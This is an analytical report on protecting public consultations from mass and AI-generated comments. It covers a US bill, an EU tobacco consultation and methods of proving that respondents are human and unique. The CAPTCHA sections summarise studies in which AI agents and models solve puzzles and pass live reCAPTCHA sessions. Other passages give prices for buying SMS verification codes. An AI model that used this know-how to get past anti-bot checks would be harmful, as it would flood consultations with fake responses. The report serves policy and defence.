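The bill's supporters can fairly answer that it does little harm to people who use AI to write, because it bans nothing and requires labels only on mass comments. Government Executive (2024) noted that an earlier version also did not try to block comments from models such as ChatGPT. The bill also responds to a real problem. Steven Balla, in a commentary for the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2024), wrote that technology makes it easier for people to keep track of rules and comment on them, but that mass campaigns and computer-generated comments can make it harder for agencies to pick out what affected people say. The Office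 of Rep. Clay Higgins puts more stress on numbers, warning that automated floods dilute legitimate views and can create "a false sense of public opinion". That worry makes sense only if somebody treats the comments as a measure of opinion, and in that case checking that commenters are human is not enough.

### The votes in 2024 and 2026

The committee approved the bill on 22 July 2026 by 24 votes to 19. Legis1, a political news and data service, reported that all the votes in favour came from Republicans and all the votes against came from Democrats. Higgins had told members that he had changed the language to meet the minority's concerns and that "no one should oppose this bill".

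Ten Democrats voted for his previous bill, H.R. 7528, when the same committee passed it by 31 votes to 9 in March 2024 (House Oversight Committee, 2024). Six of those ten voted against the 2026 bill. Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, spoke for the 2024 bill on the House floor that May. He said that agencies sometimes get the same paragraph thousands of times, and that his side had worked with Republicans to resolve its own objections and those of the administration and outside groups (Congressional Record, *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024*, 2024). The House then passed the bill by voice vote, without opposition.

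Both bills use the same sentence to require agencies to check for humans, so it can't explain why those six members changed sides. The main difference is that Comer's version no longer lets agencies post one sample of a mass comment with a count of the copies. The 2024 bill and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), as Higgins introduced it, both allowed this. Removing that power should have pleased anyone who worried about agencies hiding comments.

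Legis1 records how the members voted but not why. A likely reason is that different people would now apply the law. The bill leaves the meaning of "greatest extent possible" to OMB, and in 2024 a Democratic president's staff would have written the guidance. By July 2026 the Trump administration was in charge, and the GSA had already switched off the tool that advocacy groups used to deliver their supporters' comments. In the same session the committee approved a bill to abolish the council that coordinates the government's internal watchdogs and move some of its oversight duties to OMB. Legis1 (2026) reports that OMB had earlier withheld funds from that council. A Democrat could reasonably have supported a vague duty in 2024 and distrusted it in 2026. This is conjecture, but it points to a weakness in the text, because a check whose strictness depends on who holds the White House gives commenters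 little protection.

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee Record* (2024) shows that in November 2024 the committee had already voted 9 to 0 for a more cautious version of H.R. 7528. This version, the U.S. Senate's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024), removed the duty to check whether commenters were human, the labels and the agency policies. Instead, it asked OMB to report every year for five years on how common mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments were, what effect they had, and what agencies were doing about them. The bill kept the GAO report and authorised no new money.

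This was the only version to mention falsely attributed comments. It also put the steps in a better order, since Congress would have learned how large each problem was before telling agencies which one to check for. The committee reported the bill on 17 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it never became law. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct in its entry *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2024).

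H.R. 9643 may also lapse. The last action listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) is the committee vote of 22 July. The House has been slow with AI legislation in general. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Unless both chambers pass H.R. 9643 before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

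### The EU tobacco consultation, 2026

In the same year, a European Commission consultation on tobacco drew about 88,000 responses. Dutch broadcasters reported that Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, had checked about 65,000 of them and judged roughly a third to be AI-written. Most of that third traced back to a tool from the cigarette maker Philip Morris, which real customers had used to write their responses.

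The percentage of AI-written responses in this case depends on whether it is calculated from the tested responses or from all of them. A third of the 65,000 tested responses is about 22,000, or a quarter of all 88,000. If Pangram was right, that quarter is a minimum, because it assumes that none of the 23,000 untested responses were AI-written. If they contained the same share as the rest, the total would be about 29,000. "Most" of the third came from the Philip Morris tool, which means more than one in six of the tested responses, so a headline that attributes the whole third to the company overstates its part.

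Nearly every check in the table would have let these responses through. People sent them, so a CAPTCHA would have found nothing. The customers had chosen to use the tool, so most would have said yes to a message asking them to confirm. Proof of personhood would have caught only those who replied more than once. Under H.R. 9643, if it applied in Brussels, the responses would have counted as human submissions, and then someone would have had to decide whether the customers or the software had supplied the substance.

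There is a good case for treating such help as fair. Smokers and vapers have to live with the Commission's rules, and many have never written to a public body. Consultation questionnaires can be long and technical. Someone who left school at 15, has dyslexia or is writing in a second language may have a firm opinion on flavoured vapes but not know how to put it in the form officials expect. Mendelson's defence of campaign letters applies here too, since a customer who reads the draft, agrees with it and sends it is giving their own view. Rejecting the response because software worded it would mostly hurt people who find writing hard.

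The case against rests on Philip Morris's role. The company is entitled to reply in its own name, and officials would then read its arguments as those of a firm that sells cigarettes. But when its tool writes for thousands of customers, the same arguments can look like the separate experiences of ordinary people. Officials can recognise a standard letter because every copy is the same, but a language model can word each reply differently, so they may not notice that one organisation is behind them. The tool also reaches only the company's customers, who have little reason to support tighter rules. Who organised a response also matters more here than it would in a consultation about cycle lanes, because the EU has joined the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which obliges its members to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests.

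The two arguments are compatible, because the first is about whether each customer's response is genuine and the second is about how officials should read thousands of them together. A customer who told the tool "I gave up cigarettes with these and I don't want to go back" has given the Commission personal evidence, which the tool only tidied, while one who pressed a button and sent whatever came out has in effect signed a petition. Both are real people with a right to reply. Officials collecting evidence should look for what each customer added, and anyone counting responses should report the push-button ones as they would report signatures.

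Pangram can't distinguish those two customers from each other or from someone who used an ordinary chatbot with no company involved. Some of the AI-written responses that did not trace back to Philip Morris presumably came from such people. If the Commission had dropped every response Pangram flagged, it would also have excluded these people, along with anyone whose own writing Pangram misclassified.

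Officials most needed to know who had supplied the tool and what it had told people to argue. The form could have asked respondents whether an organisation had given them a text or a writing tool, and which organisation. Some would have skipped the question or lied, but ordinary customers who had used a company's tool openly had little reason to. The Commission could also require any organisation that offers such a tool to register it and publish the instructions it gives the model. Officials who had read those instructions could recognise the company's arguments in a customer's reply and see what, if anything, the customer had added.

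## Tests at the moment of submission

Asking people on the form who helped with the wording works only if they answer honestly. An entry check, which software applies when somebody submits a response, doesn't depend on honesty, but it can establish only that a visitor solved a puzzle, that their browser behaves like most people's, or that they can open an inbox, receive a text message or scan a code with a recent phone. The organiser has to infer from this that a real person is replying. For puzzles, that inference was already weak in 2023, and AI agents have made it much weaker.

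### Puzzles

In a typical CAPTCHA, the server shows the visitor a puzzle and checks their answer against a stored one. If the two match, the visitor's browser gets a short-lived token, and the site accepts the consultation response only with a valid token attached. The token shows that the puzzle was solved recently, but not whether a person or a program solved it. The first CAPTCHAs asked people to copy out distorted letters. Later ones ask them to click every photograph of a bus or drag a jigsaw piece into its gap.

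Google's reCAPTCHA v2 is the most widely used CAPTCHA. When a visitor ticks its "I'm not a robot" box, Google's software first assesses the browser, its cookies and its history. It shows a picture puzzle only if the result is doubtful.

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared the results with published figures for bots. People took 9 to 15 seconds to solve distorted-text puzzles, while bots took less than one second and got 99.8% right. On reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles, people got 81% right and bots 85%. On hCaptcha, a rival with similar pictures, people got 71–81% right and bots 98%. The bot figures come from different papers and conditions, so a gap as small as 81% to 85% means little. But people had no clear advantage on any type of puzzle with figures for both.

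A year later, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, reported solving 100% of reCAPTCHA v2's picture challenges, compared with 68–71% in earlier work. The 100% figure is generous, because their program identified about 82% of individual pictures correctly and often needed ten or more puzzles to get through. In one run they gave up after about 200 puzzles, apparently because Google's system had flagged the traffic. But people didn't need significantly fewer puzzles than the program, and the researchers found evidence that cookies and browsing history strongly influenced Google's decision.

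Specialists built those programs for the purpose. Since 2025 researchers have also tested general-purpose AI agents. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Open CaptchaWorld*, made 225 puzzles of 20 types, leaving out distorted text and simple picture recognition because ordinary classifiers could already solve those. People solved 93.3%, and the best of nine models, OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%. (Each model seems to have tried each type about once, so 40% probably means eight puzzles out of 20.)

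*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) used the same 20 types in a test of 4,000 new puzzles. Two human testers averaged 94.1%. Three commercial models scored between 49.4% and 69.2%, and a small model that the team had trained on such puzzles scored 71.7%, or about 86% with five tries at each. On the familiar task of picking the matching pictures from a grid of nine, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 64.0% and the testers 65.5%. The testers still did much better at adding up several dice, scoring 83.0% against 22.5% for the best model, but an organiser who relied on dice would turn away about one honest person in six at the first attempt.

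Some CAPTCHAs also check how the visitor solved the puzzle, such as the path and timing of a drag. For a few months this looked like a much better defence. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90.0% on plain pages and 62% of the harder variants. When the test also checked how the model solved the puzzles, Opus fell to 23.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 45.0%.

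By October, Song, Peng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* that GPT-5.5 scored 80.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 75.6% on nine types of puzzle from that benchmark, in tests that still checked how the models solved them. The models ran inside software the team had built for the task. With three other sets of agent software, the same two models scored between 23% and 67%, so the scores depend on the software as well as the model.

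The benchmarks all use puzzles on the researchers' own servers, but live reCAPTCHA has been no better at stopping bots. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, passed 92.6% of 500 live sessions using free models on an ordinary laptop, even though those models solved only 58% of one kind of puzzle and 43.5% of the other. A visitor who fails a puzzle usually gets another, and a program that is right half the time has a 94% chance of solving at least one of four.

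### Invisible risk scores

Google's reCAPTCHA v3 never shows a puzzle. It works in four steps:

1. The site owner adds Google's code to the form.
2. While the visitor uses the page, the code collects signals about the browser and what the visitor does. When the visitor submits the form, the browser receives a token.
3. The site's server sends the token to Google, which returns a score from 0.0 (very likely a bot) to 1.0 (very likely genuine).
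4. The server compares the score with a threshold that the site owner has chosen, and accepts the response, rejects it or asks for something more.

The signals include browser characteristics, cookies and browsing history, according to Sivakorn and Gottlieb, so the score partly reflects how much Google already knows about the browser. A high score means the visit resembles others that Google's system treats as genuine, but no score shows whether a person chose to send the response. One of the reasons Google gives for a score is that the visit matches the behaviour of an automated agent, which would apply when the man with failing eyesight asks his agent to file his objection to the bus cuts.

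Google's developer guide, *reCAPTCHA v3*, suggests starting with a threshold of 0.5 and adjusting it based on the site's own traffic. It also advises site owners to act behind the scenes instead of blocking visitors, such as by sending risky comments to a moderator or asking people with low scores to confirm an email address. This is good advice for a consultation, but site owners don't have to follow it.

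The score is also coarse. Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* lists 11 possible levels, but a site without a billing account gets only four of them: 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. If a council on that plan raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, the same people pass, but raising it to 0.8 rejects everyone who scored 0.7. Scores may also differ from their long-term values during the first seven days on a new site, which is a quarter of the time for a four-week consultation that sets up its own page.

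Turnstile, a rival service from the internet company Cloudflare, runs small programs in the visitor's browser that need no input. Some make the browser do a calculation that takes a moment for one submission but adds up over 100,000. Others look for browser quirks and signs of human behaviour. On the recommended setting, the visitor's risk level determines whether Turnstile shows a checkbox.

People who fail a risk score seldom find out why. Google sends the score to the site's server, not to the visitor. The site can get a reason only if it has a billing account, and the standard reasons are five short codes, such as one for an unusual amount of traffic from the same source. If the council rejected the comment on the street closure that Maria drafted with a chatbot, an officer who looked it up might find only a score of 0.3. The council also has a motive not to explain the rejection, because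 an explanation that helped Maria would also help people who run bots.

### Emailed links and text-message codes

To confirm an email address, the server generates a long random code, stores it with the response and emails the visitor a link that contains it. The response stays pending until somebody opens the link. This shows that somebody with access to the inbox acted on the message, but not that the inbox belongs to the person named on the response or that its owner has no other inboxes. The FCC's form had such a check in 2017, but few comments are known to have gone through it.

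An emailed confirmation link is most useful when the message quotes the response and asks whether the recipient wrote it. Such a message would have exposed most of the stolen names in 2017. A fraudster who expects the check will give an address he controls, so the message will never reach the victim, but he then has to find an inbox for each response.

A text-message code works the same way, except that the visitor reads a short number from a phone and types it into the form. This shows that the visitor could receive messages at that phone number at that moment. Phone numbers are harder to collect than inboxes, which is why many platforms ask for one.

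Verification codes are also bought and sold. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes an index, built by researchers at the University of Cambridge, that tracks the daily price of a single text-message verification in 197 countries and for more than 500 platforms. Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) puts the typical price of a throwaway number at under 30 US cents. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives averages of 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X and Instagram and 12 cents for Amazon. The Jerusalem Post quotes one of the researchers, Jon Roozenbeek, as saying the costs were "absolutely trivial". They are for a company buying influence, but may not be for an individual who wants a million codes.

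### Checks on the device and the connection

Device attestation relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into a phone's hardware. The website sends a random number, the phone signs it with the key, and the manufacturer vouches that the signature came from a genuine, unmodified device. Passing the test shows that an approved kind of phone was used. Attestation alone doesn't show that a person was operating the phone, since the owner may have had a program do it, or that each participant is a different person, since someone may own ten phones.

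Apple's private access tokens, which iPhones have supported since 2022, let websites check for bots without identifying the user. When a website asks for a token, the phone contacts Apple, which checks the device and its account. A separate company then signs the token, and the website verifies the signature. Apple doesn't learn which website the user is visiting, and the website doesn't learn which device they are using.

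Google moved in a similar direction in April 2026, when it made reCAPTCHA part of a larger product called Fraud Defense. Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, describes a new challenge that requires suspicious visitors to scan a QR code with a phone. iPhones need iOS 15 or later, and Android phones need a recent version of Google Play Services, the background software Google supplies with official Android. heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* points out that versions of Android without Google's software could have trouble.

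Kushnir (2026), writing for a rival CAPTCHA company, links the new phone check to Web Environment Integrity, a plan for attestation in web browsers that Google withdrew after privacy advocates objected. He has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the objection that phone and software makers would decide who gets through applies to any form of attestation. The phone check is still experimental, and Google offers picture and audio puzzles to people who can't complete it, so the check can't be much stronger than those puzzles while they remain available.

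A much simpler test is a rate limit, where the server accepts only a set number of responses from each internet address in a given time. At five an hour, someone using one address could send 7,200 responses in a 60-day consultation, and would need more than two years to send 100,000. With 14 addresses, they could send 100,000 within the 60 days. The limit stops a crude script on one machine but doesn't show who is replying.

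### What 100,000 fake responses would cost

A check that machines can pass may still help if passing it costs money, because someone submitting 100,000 fake responses has to pay 100,000 times, while an honest person pays once.

Without an entry check, a faker pays only to write and run the software, and that cost is the same in every case below. An emailed link adds the cost of an inbox, which is close to nothing if the organiser accepts disposable addresses, as the FCC did. If the organiser refuses them, the faker needs accounts with an ordinary provider. As a rough guide to their price, Malaysiakini's *'Verifying' fake accounts via SMS cheaper than your coffee* (2025) reports that a code for opening a Google account cost 5 cents in Malaysia.

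For text-message codes, the table uses The Star's averages and the upper end of Reuters' range. Sellers price codes by platform, so the price for a council's website might differ.

| Entry check | Added cost per response | Added cost of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| Emailed link, any address accepted | About $0 | About $0 |
| Emailed link, disposable addresses refused | About $0.05 | About $5,000 |
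| Text-message code, average prices | $0.08–$0.12 | $8,000–$12,000 |
| Text-message code, upper end | $0.30 | $30,000 |

A picture CAPTCHA would cost more to get past than an email link, which is free, but less than a text-message code. Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite a 2025 solver that cost 2.4 cents a puzzle and got 60.7% right, or about 4 cents per success and $4,000 for 100,000 successes. Their own free models bring that cost close to zero.

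Whether $10,000 is a deterrent depends on who is paying. The college student who sent the FCC 7.7 million comments would have needed at least $600,000 for text-message codes, and presumably would have given up. Broadband for America paid $4.2 million for 8.5 million fake comments, or about 49 cents each, so codes at average prices would have raised its costs by only about a fifth. Codes for the 90,835 responses that the British health department flagged in its vaping consultation would have cost $7,000 to $11,000, which is a lot for an individual vaper but very little for a company that sells vapes.

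Tests also take honest people's time and privacy. In the study by Searles and colleagues, picture puzzles took people 15 to 26 seconds. In a follow-up, 174 of the 574 people who started a series of CAPTCHAs gave up before the end, although the study paid them to finish. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a large study of reCAPTCHA v2 in real use, found that 40% of participants thought the picture version was annoying, compared with fewer than 10% for the checkbox alone. A text-message code requires less patience, but the worker who wants to report her chemical plant anonymously would have to give her phone number.

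For most consultations, emailing respondents a confirmation link and refusing disposable addresses looks like the best trade-off. This takes an honest person perhaps a minute, makes faking somewhat harder, and gives the organiser a way to ask people whether they sent the response. A text-message code makes sense when officials will count the answers and somebody with a modest budget wants to change the total.

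### What consultation sites use now

The European Commission asks people to sign in to its "Have Your Say" portal before they respond. They can use an EU Login account, which they open by confirming an email address, or an existing account with a company such as Google or Facebook. Either method shows that the respondent controls an account, but one person can hold several.

A speaker at a public meeting of the US General Services Administration (GSA) in January 2020 proposed scoring each commenter and flagging those below a threshold for further review. Nextgov's *GSA Wants More Ideas To Stop Fake Commenters From Flooding Rulemaking Process* (2020) reports that he suggested a second login step, a phone call or "the dreaded reCAPTCHA widget", and expected any of them to stop most bots with little disruption to real users.

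When the GSA relaunched Regulations.gov in February 2021, it announced that its reCAPTCHA check "only permits 'real people' to access the site". Commenters tick the "I am not a robot" box and can still comment anonymously, according to GSA's *Celebrating the 75th anniversary of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2021). The claim about real people was optimistic in 2021, when bots could already solve such puzzles, and it is plainly wrong after Sivakorn and Gottlieb's result, though the box still stops simple scripts.

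Google has automatically made every existing reCAPTCHA customer a Fraud Defense customer, without changing their settings. An agency that uses reCAPTCHA can therefore adopt the phone check without buying anything new. Some members of the public would then have to use a recent phone or solve the old puzzles before they could comment on a rule.

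## Proof that each participant is one person

One person can have several phones, email addresses and phone numbers, so the usual entry checks can't show that 3,000 responses came from 3,000 people. To make sure nobody has answered under several names, the council must tie each response to something a person has only one of, such as an entry in a population register or a pair of irises, or to something a person can't do in two places at once, such as attend a meeting at noon on Saturday.

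### The Sybil attack

A consultation needs separate proof that a participant is human and that they haven't already taken part. A video call might convince the council that Tom is human. If he changes his appearance and calls again next week under his brother's name, the second call will show equally well that he is human. To catch him, the council would have to compare him with everyone it has already accepted, or see everyone at the same time. Unlike a test for humans, a test for uniqueness usually needs a lasting record of people, and that record causes most of the legal and technical trouble in this field.

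Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, showed in 2002 how little a system can do without a trusted authority to keep such a record. In his model, a computer receives messages over a network and has no other contact with the senders. Without an authority, it can test each sender itself or rely on senders it has already accepted to vouch for new ones. Douceur proved a limit on each approach, and then a second limit on each that depends on timing:

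1. Suppose the test uses up a resource, such as computing time. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as ρ people. A puzzle that an old phone can just solve in the allowed minute lets a machine 1,000 times as fast pass as 1,000 people.
2. Everyone must take the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can pass, free up the machine and pass again under another name, without limit.
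3. If q accepted members are enough to vouch for a newcomer, then q dishonest members can vouch for any number of people who don't exist.
4. An attacker can also fool honest vouchers. If C honest members vouch at different times, one attacker can introduce himself to each group of q members under a different name and gain C/q identities. With 1,000 members and five vouchers per newcomer, that makes 200.

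Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under conditions that no large system can meet. He did not explain how the authority should ensure that each person gets only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that in practice somebody has to do this by hand or in person, and also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

### Official registers

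The simplest method is to check participants against a list the government already keeps with one entry per person. On Decide Madrid, the city council's participation website, anyone can open an account, but only people on the municipal register of residents can vote. Residents enter their identity document number, date of birth and postcode, and the site checks these against the register. Decidim, free software that began with Barcelona's city council, leaves the choice of method to the organiser, who can connect the site to a local census, post a code to each home or have staff inspect identity documents.

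Checking respondents against a register is the only method in this section that tests both whether each is a separate person and whether they are entitled to respond, since everyone on the register lives in the city. The check fails when someone responds under another person's name. Tom knows his brother's date of birth and could probably find his identity card, and the marketing firms of 2017 showed how easily someone with a large file of personal details can pass a look-up. A posted code is safer because Tom would have to intercept a letter. The register also leaves out residents who never signed up, and the council can see who wrote each response unless it deliberately keeps identities separate from responses.

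Under a 2024 regulation, every EU member state must offer residents at least one digital identity wallet, a free phone app that holds state-issued identity data, by December 2026. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes what the specifications allowed at the end of October. Each person's identity data must be unique within the state that issues them. A European Commission discussion paper accepts that proving possession of these data is enough to show that a user is human, provided that a limit stops people from reusing the proof.

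No wallet release includes that limit yet. A wallet must be able to generate a separate pseudonym for each organisation, so that the organisation can recognise a returning user without learning their name. But the current design also requires wallets to let a user hold several pseudonyms with the same organisation and delete them. Tom could answer a consultation under one pseudonym, delete it and answer again under another. The designers still list a one-per-person pseudonym as a requirement and consider it necessary in the long run.

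The council could ask for the identity data instead and reject duplicates. It would then know who had written what, and two councils that compared records could see that the same person had written to both. It would also have to register as an organisation entitled to query wallets, under rules that apply from 24 December 2026. Cryptographers have built a way to prove possession of a valid credential without showing it, in under a second on a phone, but the published specification leaves out pseudonyms, and the EU's reference wallet app doesn't switch the feature on. *TrustED tests whether Europe's digital identity model can preserve privacy* (Singal, 2026) reports that TrustED, an EU-funded project, is testing wallets alongside privacy-preserving technologies. For now, a European organiser can use the wallet to collect unique responses or anonymous ones, but not responses that are both.

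### Iris scans

World, formerly Worldcoin, runs the largest scheme built specifically for proof of personhood, and it tells people apart by their irises. By its own count it has verified about 18 million people, according to Porcelli. It launched in July 2023 together with a cryptocurrency, which it pays to people who register. (Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, co-founded the company that developed it.) The Bavarian Data Protection Authority (2025) investigated the system and described how it worked:

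1. A phone app generates two linked numbers, a private key that stays on the phone and a public key that anyone may see. The public key becomes the user's World ID.
2. The user agrees to the processing of biometric data and holds up a QR code from the app to the Orb, a camera device that World designed.
3. Software in the Orb judges whether a real person is standing there and whether they are wearing a contact lens with a fake iris pattern.
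4. The Orb photographs the eyes and runs the images through a mathematical filter, which gives a complex number for each point. It keeps only which of four regions each number falls in, and writes the result as a string of 0s and 1s, the iris code. Discarding the detail makes the code less sensitive to the angle of the eye.
5. The Orb sends the code to World's servers over an encrypted connection.
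6. The servers compare the code with every stored code and work out the share of digits that differ, known as the Hamming distance. The short codes 10110010 and 10110110 differ in one digit out of eight, a distance of 0.125. Two scans of the same eye should differ in a small share of digits, while codes from different eyes differ in roughly half.
7. If the distance to any stored code is below a set threshold, the Orb signals that this person has already registered. Otherwise World stores the code and publishes the public key on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The iris code does not go on the blockchain.

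The Orb checks that a participant is human in step 3, and the servers check that they are unique in step 6. Unlike the population register, this method needs no identity papers or government, and nobody can get a second pair of irises. But everyone has to trust the device. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that outsiders can't easily confirm that special hardware has no back door, and that publishing its design, as World has done, only partly solves this problem.

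### Why duplicate checks get harder as a scheme grows

Matching is never perfect, and each newcomer's code has to differ from every code already stored. Let f be the false match rate, the chance that the codes of two different people look like a match, and let N be the number of people enrolled. A newcomer avoids a false match with any one of them with probability 1 − f, and with all of them with probability (1 − f)^N, if the comparisons are independent. The chance of a false rejection is therefore

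1 − (1 − f)^N ≈ N × f

where the approximation holds as long as N × f is small.

Suppose f is one in ten billion and N is 20 million, which is close to World's present size. Then N × f is 0.002, so the system wrongly refuses 0.2% of newcomers. This rate rises from zero as the scheme grows, so it averages about 0.1%, and the system will have turned away about 20,000 real people by the time it reaches 20 million. The value of f is an assumption, not a measurement of World's system.

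| People already enrolled | Chance of refusing a genuine newcomer, if f is 1 in 10 billion | f needed to keep that chance at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 in 50 million |
| 20 million | 0.2% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 450 million (about the EU's population) | 4.4% | 1 in 225 billion |
| 8 billion (about everyone alive) | 55% | 1 in 4 trillion |

World's engineers could lower the false match rate, f, by counting only very similar iris codes as a match. But two scans of the same eye are never quite the same, so more people could then register twice. Better cameras or longer codes would reduce both errors.

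Checking a newcomer's biometrics against those of everyone already enrolled produces more false matches as a scheme grows. Phones that unlock by face avoid this problem because they compare the user with one stored face. Population registers avoid it because two identity numbers are either the same or different. A small scheme can also use much less accurate biometrics than a large one. In a town with 5,000 participants, a method that confuses one pair of people in a million would wrongly refuse about 0.5% of newcomers.

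### World and the data protection authorities

The same need to compare every newcomer with everyone else caused World's main legal problem. World scans a person once but reuses their code whenever somebody else registers. It asked people to consent to the scan and to the comparison at registration, but claimed a "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent, for keeping the code and comparing later arrivals with it.

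In March 2024 Spain's data protection agency ordered the project to stop collecting personal data there, and the National Court upheld the order. According to the Spanish law firm Letslaw, Tools for Humanity, the company behind the project, made a legally binding commitment that June to suspend its activity.

World has its European headquarters in Bavaria, so the authority there led the investigation for the EU. In December 2024 it ordered World to get explicit consent for storing and re-using the codes, to give people a way to have them erased, and to stop the comparisons until both changes were in place. World also had to delete the data it had collected in Europe since the launch. The authority reprimanded World for keeping iris codes as plain text in a database until May 2024. World would have to pay a total of €440,000 if it ignored every order, and the authority reserved the right to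 impose fines as well.

One of World's three main answers was that the codes weren't personal data, because it did not link them to names and used them only to check that each person was unique. This is unconvincing, because a code that can be matched to the same eye a year later singles out one individual even without a name.

World also said that the decision dealt with practices it had given up, and Biometric Update quotes Damien Kieran, chief privacy officer of Tools for Humanity, making the same point. Since May 2024 World has split each code into three pieces, which separate parties store and compare without putting them back together, and it says that it deleted the old codes. ID Tech's *German Regulator Orders Worldcoin to Delete Biometric Data Over GDPR Violations* (2024) removed a sentence about an order to delete early data because World had already deleted it. These changes to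 World's practices largely answer the complaint about plain text. But eight of the authority's orders concern the pieces, which it also told World to erase, and it had not yet verified that the old codes were gone or finished examining the new technique. Two of the parties handling the pieces were World's own German subsidiary and Tools for Humanity, under contracts that penalised putting the pieces together, so at that stage the protection depended partly on companies inside the project restraining each other.

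The third answer was that a system based on consent would defeat its own purpose, since people could withdraw and have their codes erased. If Tom deleted his code, he could register again as a new person. World has a point, because a right to be forgotten conflicts with any check that relies on a record of who has already registered.

World appealed, according to BeInCrypto's *German Regulator Orders Worldcoin to Delete User Iris Scans*. The deadlines run from the date the decision becomes definitive, so the appeal also postpones them. Adler and colleagues note that several other governments had investigated or restricted the project by 2024, and that some later lifted their restrictions. The company has kept expanding despite the dispute. In October 2026 it launched tools that let banks check whether a customer is human and whether a human is behind an AI agent, according to Singal's *World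 brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026).

### Gatherings and vouching

A pseudonym party ensures that each person gets only one token, without keeping any record. The organisers invite everyone who wants a token to come to one of several halls by noon. At noon they shut the doors in every hall, and each person gets one token on the way out. Nobody shows a document or gives a name. The method satisfies Douceur's condition that all tests happen at the same time, and the resource it tests is a human body, which a rich attacker has only one of, like everyone else.

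Handing out tokens in person on a set day excludes anyone who is working, ill or far from a hall that day, and the organisers have to repeat the event whenever the tokens expire. Dishonest organisers at one hall can hand out as many extra tokens as they like.

Other schemes ask members to vouch for each other online. In BrightID, users confirm connections with people they know, and software looks for accounts whose connections seem unnatural, such as a cluster with hardly any links to the rest of the network. Applicants to Proof of Humanity must submit a video of themselves, pay a deposit and have an existing member vouch for them, and others can challenge an entry they think is false. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022.

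Adler and colleagues judge that vouching is good evidence that a person exists but poor evidence that they are unique, because someone may get credentials through two separate social circles. If Tom's colleagues vouch for him under one name and his football team vouches for him under another, he can get two credentials without anyone else lying. This is an everyday example of the fourth of Douceur's limits. Comparing members' photographs or other biometrics would help, but many people join such schemes to avoid biometric checks.

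Idena, another online scheme, copied the timing of the pseudonym party by having all its members solve puzzles in the same short session, so that one person couldn't keep up several accounts. According to a study that Porcelli cites, the network broke up into hidden pools, whose organisers controlled other people's accounts and at best paid them for access. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. The puzzles may well have worked as intended, since each account could still have belonged to a real person who handed over control of it.

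### Paying for an identity

The last method is to attach a cost to each identity, which requires no record of anyone's face, documents or friends. *TwoStepDemocracy* (Verlaan and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a prototype that lets the users of a piece of software vote on how to change it. One person can easily generate many cryptographic key pairs, so a key pair alone does not show that its holder is unique. The prototype therefore attaches a cost to each identity. It also separates funding from voting, so donating to a project buys no votes. But by Douceur's reasoning, anyone who can bear the cost of ten identities can still have ten.

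A fee of $1 per comment would have tripled the cost of Broadband for America's 2017 campaign to about $12.7 million, which the industry might still have paid. The college student would have owed $7.7 million. A pensioner would also have had to pay the government to object to its proposal. Adler and colleagues similarly criticize subscriptions that websites charge to keep bots out, because the charges burden people with low incomes most and do little to deter attackers who expect large profits. A refundable deposit is fairer, but only to people who can spare the money for a few weeks.

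### Personhood credentials

A problem with all the methods so far is that the organisation that checks people learns something about them. Adler and colleagues propose to separate this check from the use of its result. An issuer, which could be a government, a charity or a company, uses documents, biometrics or vouching to confirm that somebody is a person who has not enrolled with it before, and gives them a personhood credential. The holder can then prove to any website that they have one, without showing which one. The proposal requires that each issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to link a person's visits to different sites through the credential, even if the issuer and the sites share their records.

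The cryptography that makes this possible can work as follows, if Maria wants to respond to the street consultation:

1. Maria's phone generates a private key s, which stays on the phone, and a matching public key p.
2. The issuer checks that Maria is a person who hasn't enrolled before, and adds p to its list of valid keys, L.
3. The consultation has its own label, c. Maria's phone computes n = H(s, c), where H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.
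4. The phone also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is "I know a private key s whose public key is on L, and n = H(s, c)."
5. Maria sends her response together with n and the proof. The council checks the proof. If it has not seen n before, it accepts the response and stores n.

Cryptographers call n a nullifier. If Maria responds again, the same s and c produce the same n, and the council sees a duplicate. For a consultation on library hours, labelled c′, her phone computes H(s, c′), which has no visible connection with n. The issuer knows p but not s, so it can't work out n.

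Adler and colleagues describe giving each person one pseudonym per service. If a national portal used the same pseudonym for a person across its whole site, it could see that the same unnamed person had commented on abortion, immigration and a local quarry, and might well guess who it was. A new pseudonym for each consultation avoids this and still limits everyone to one response to each.

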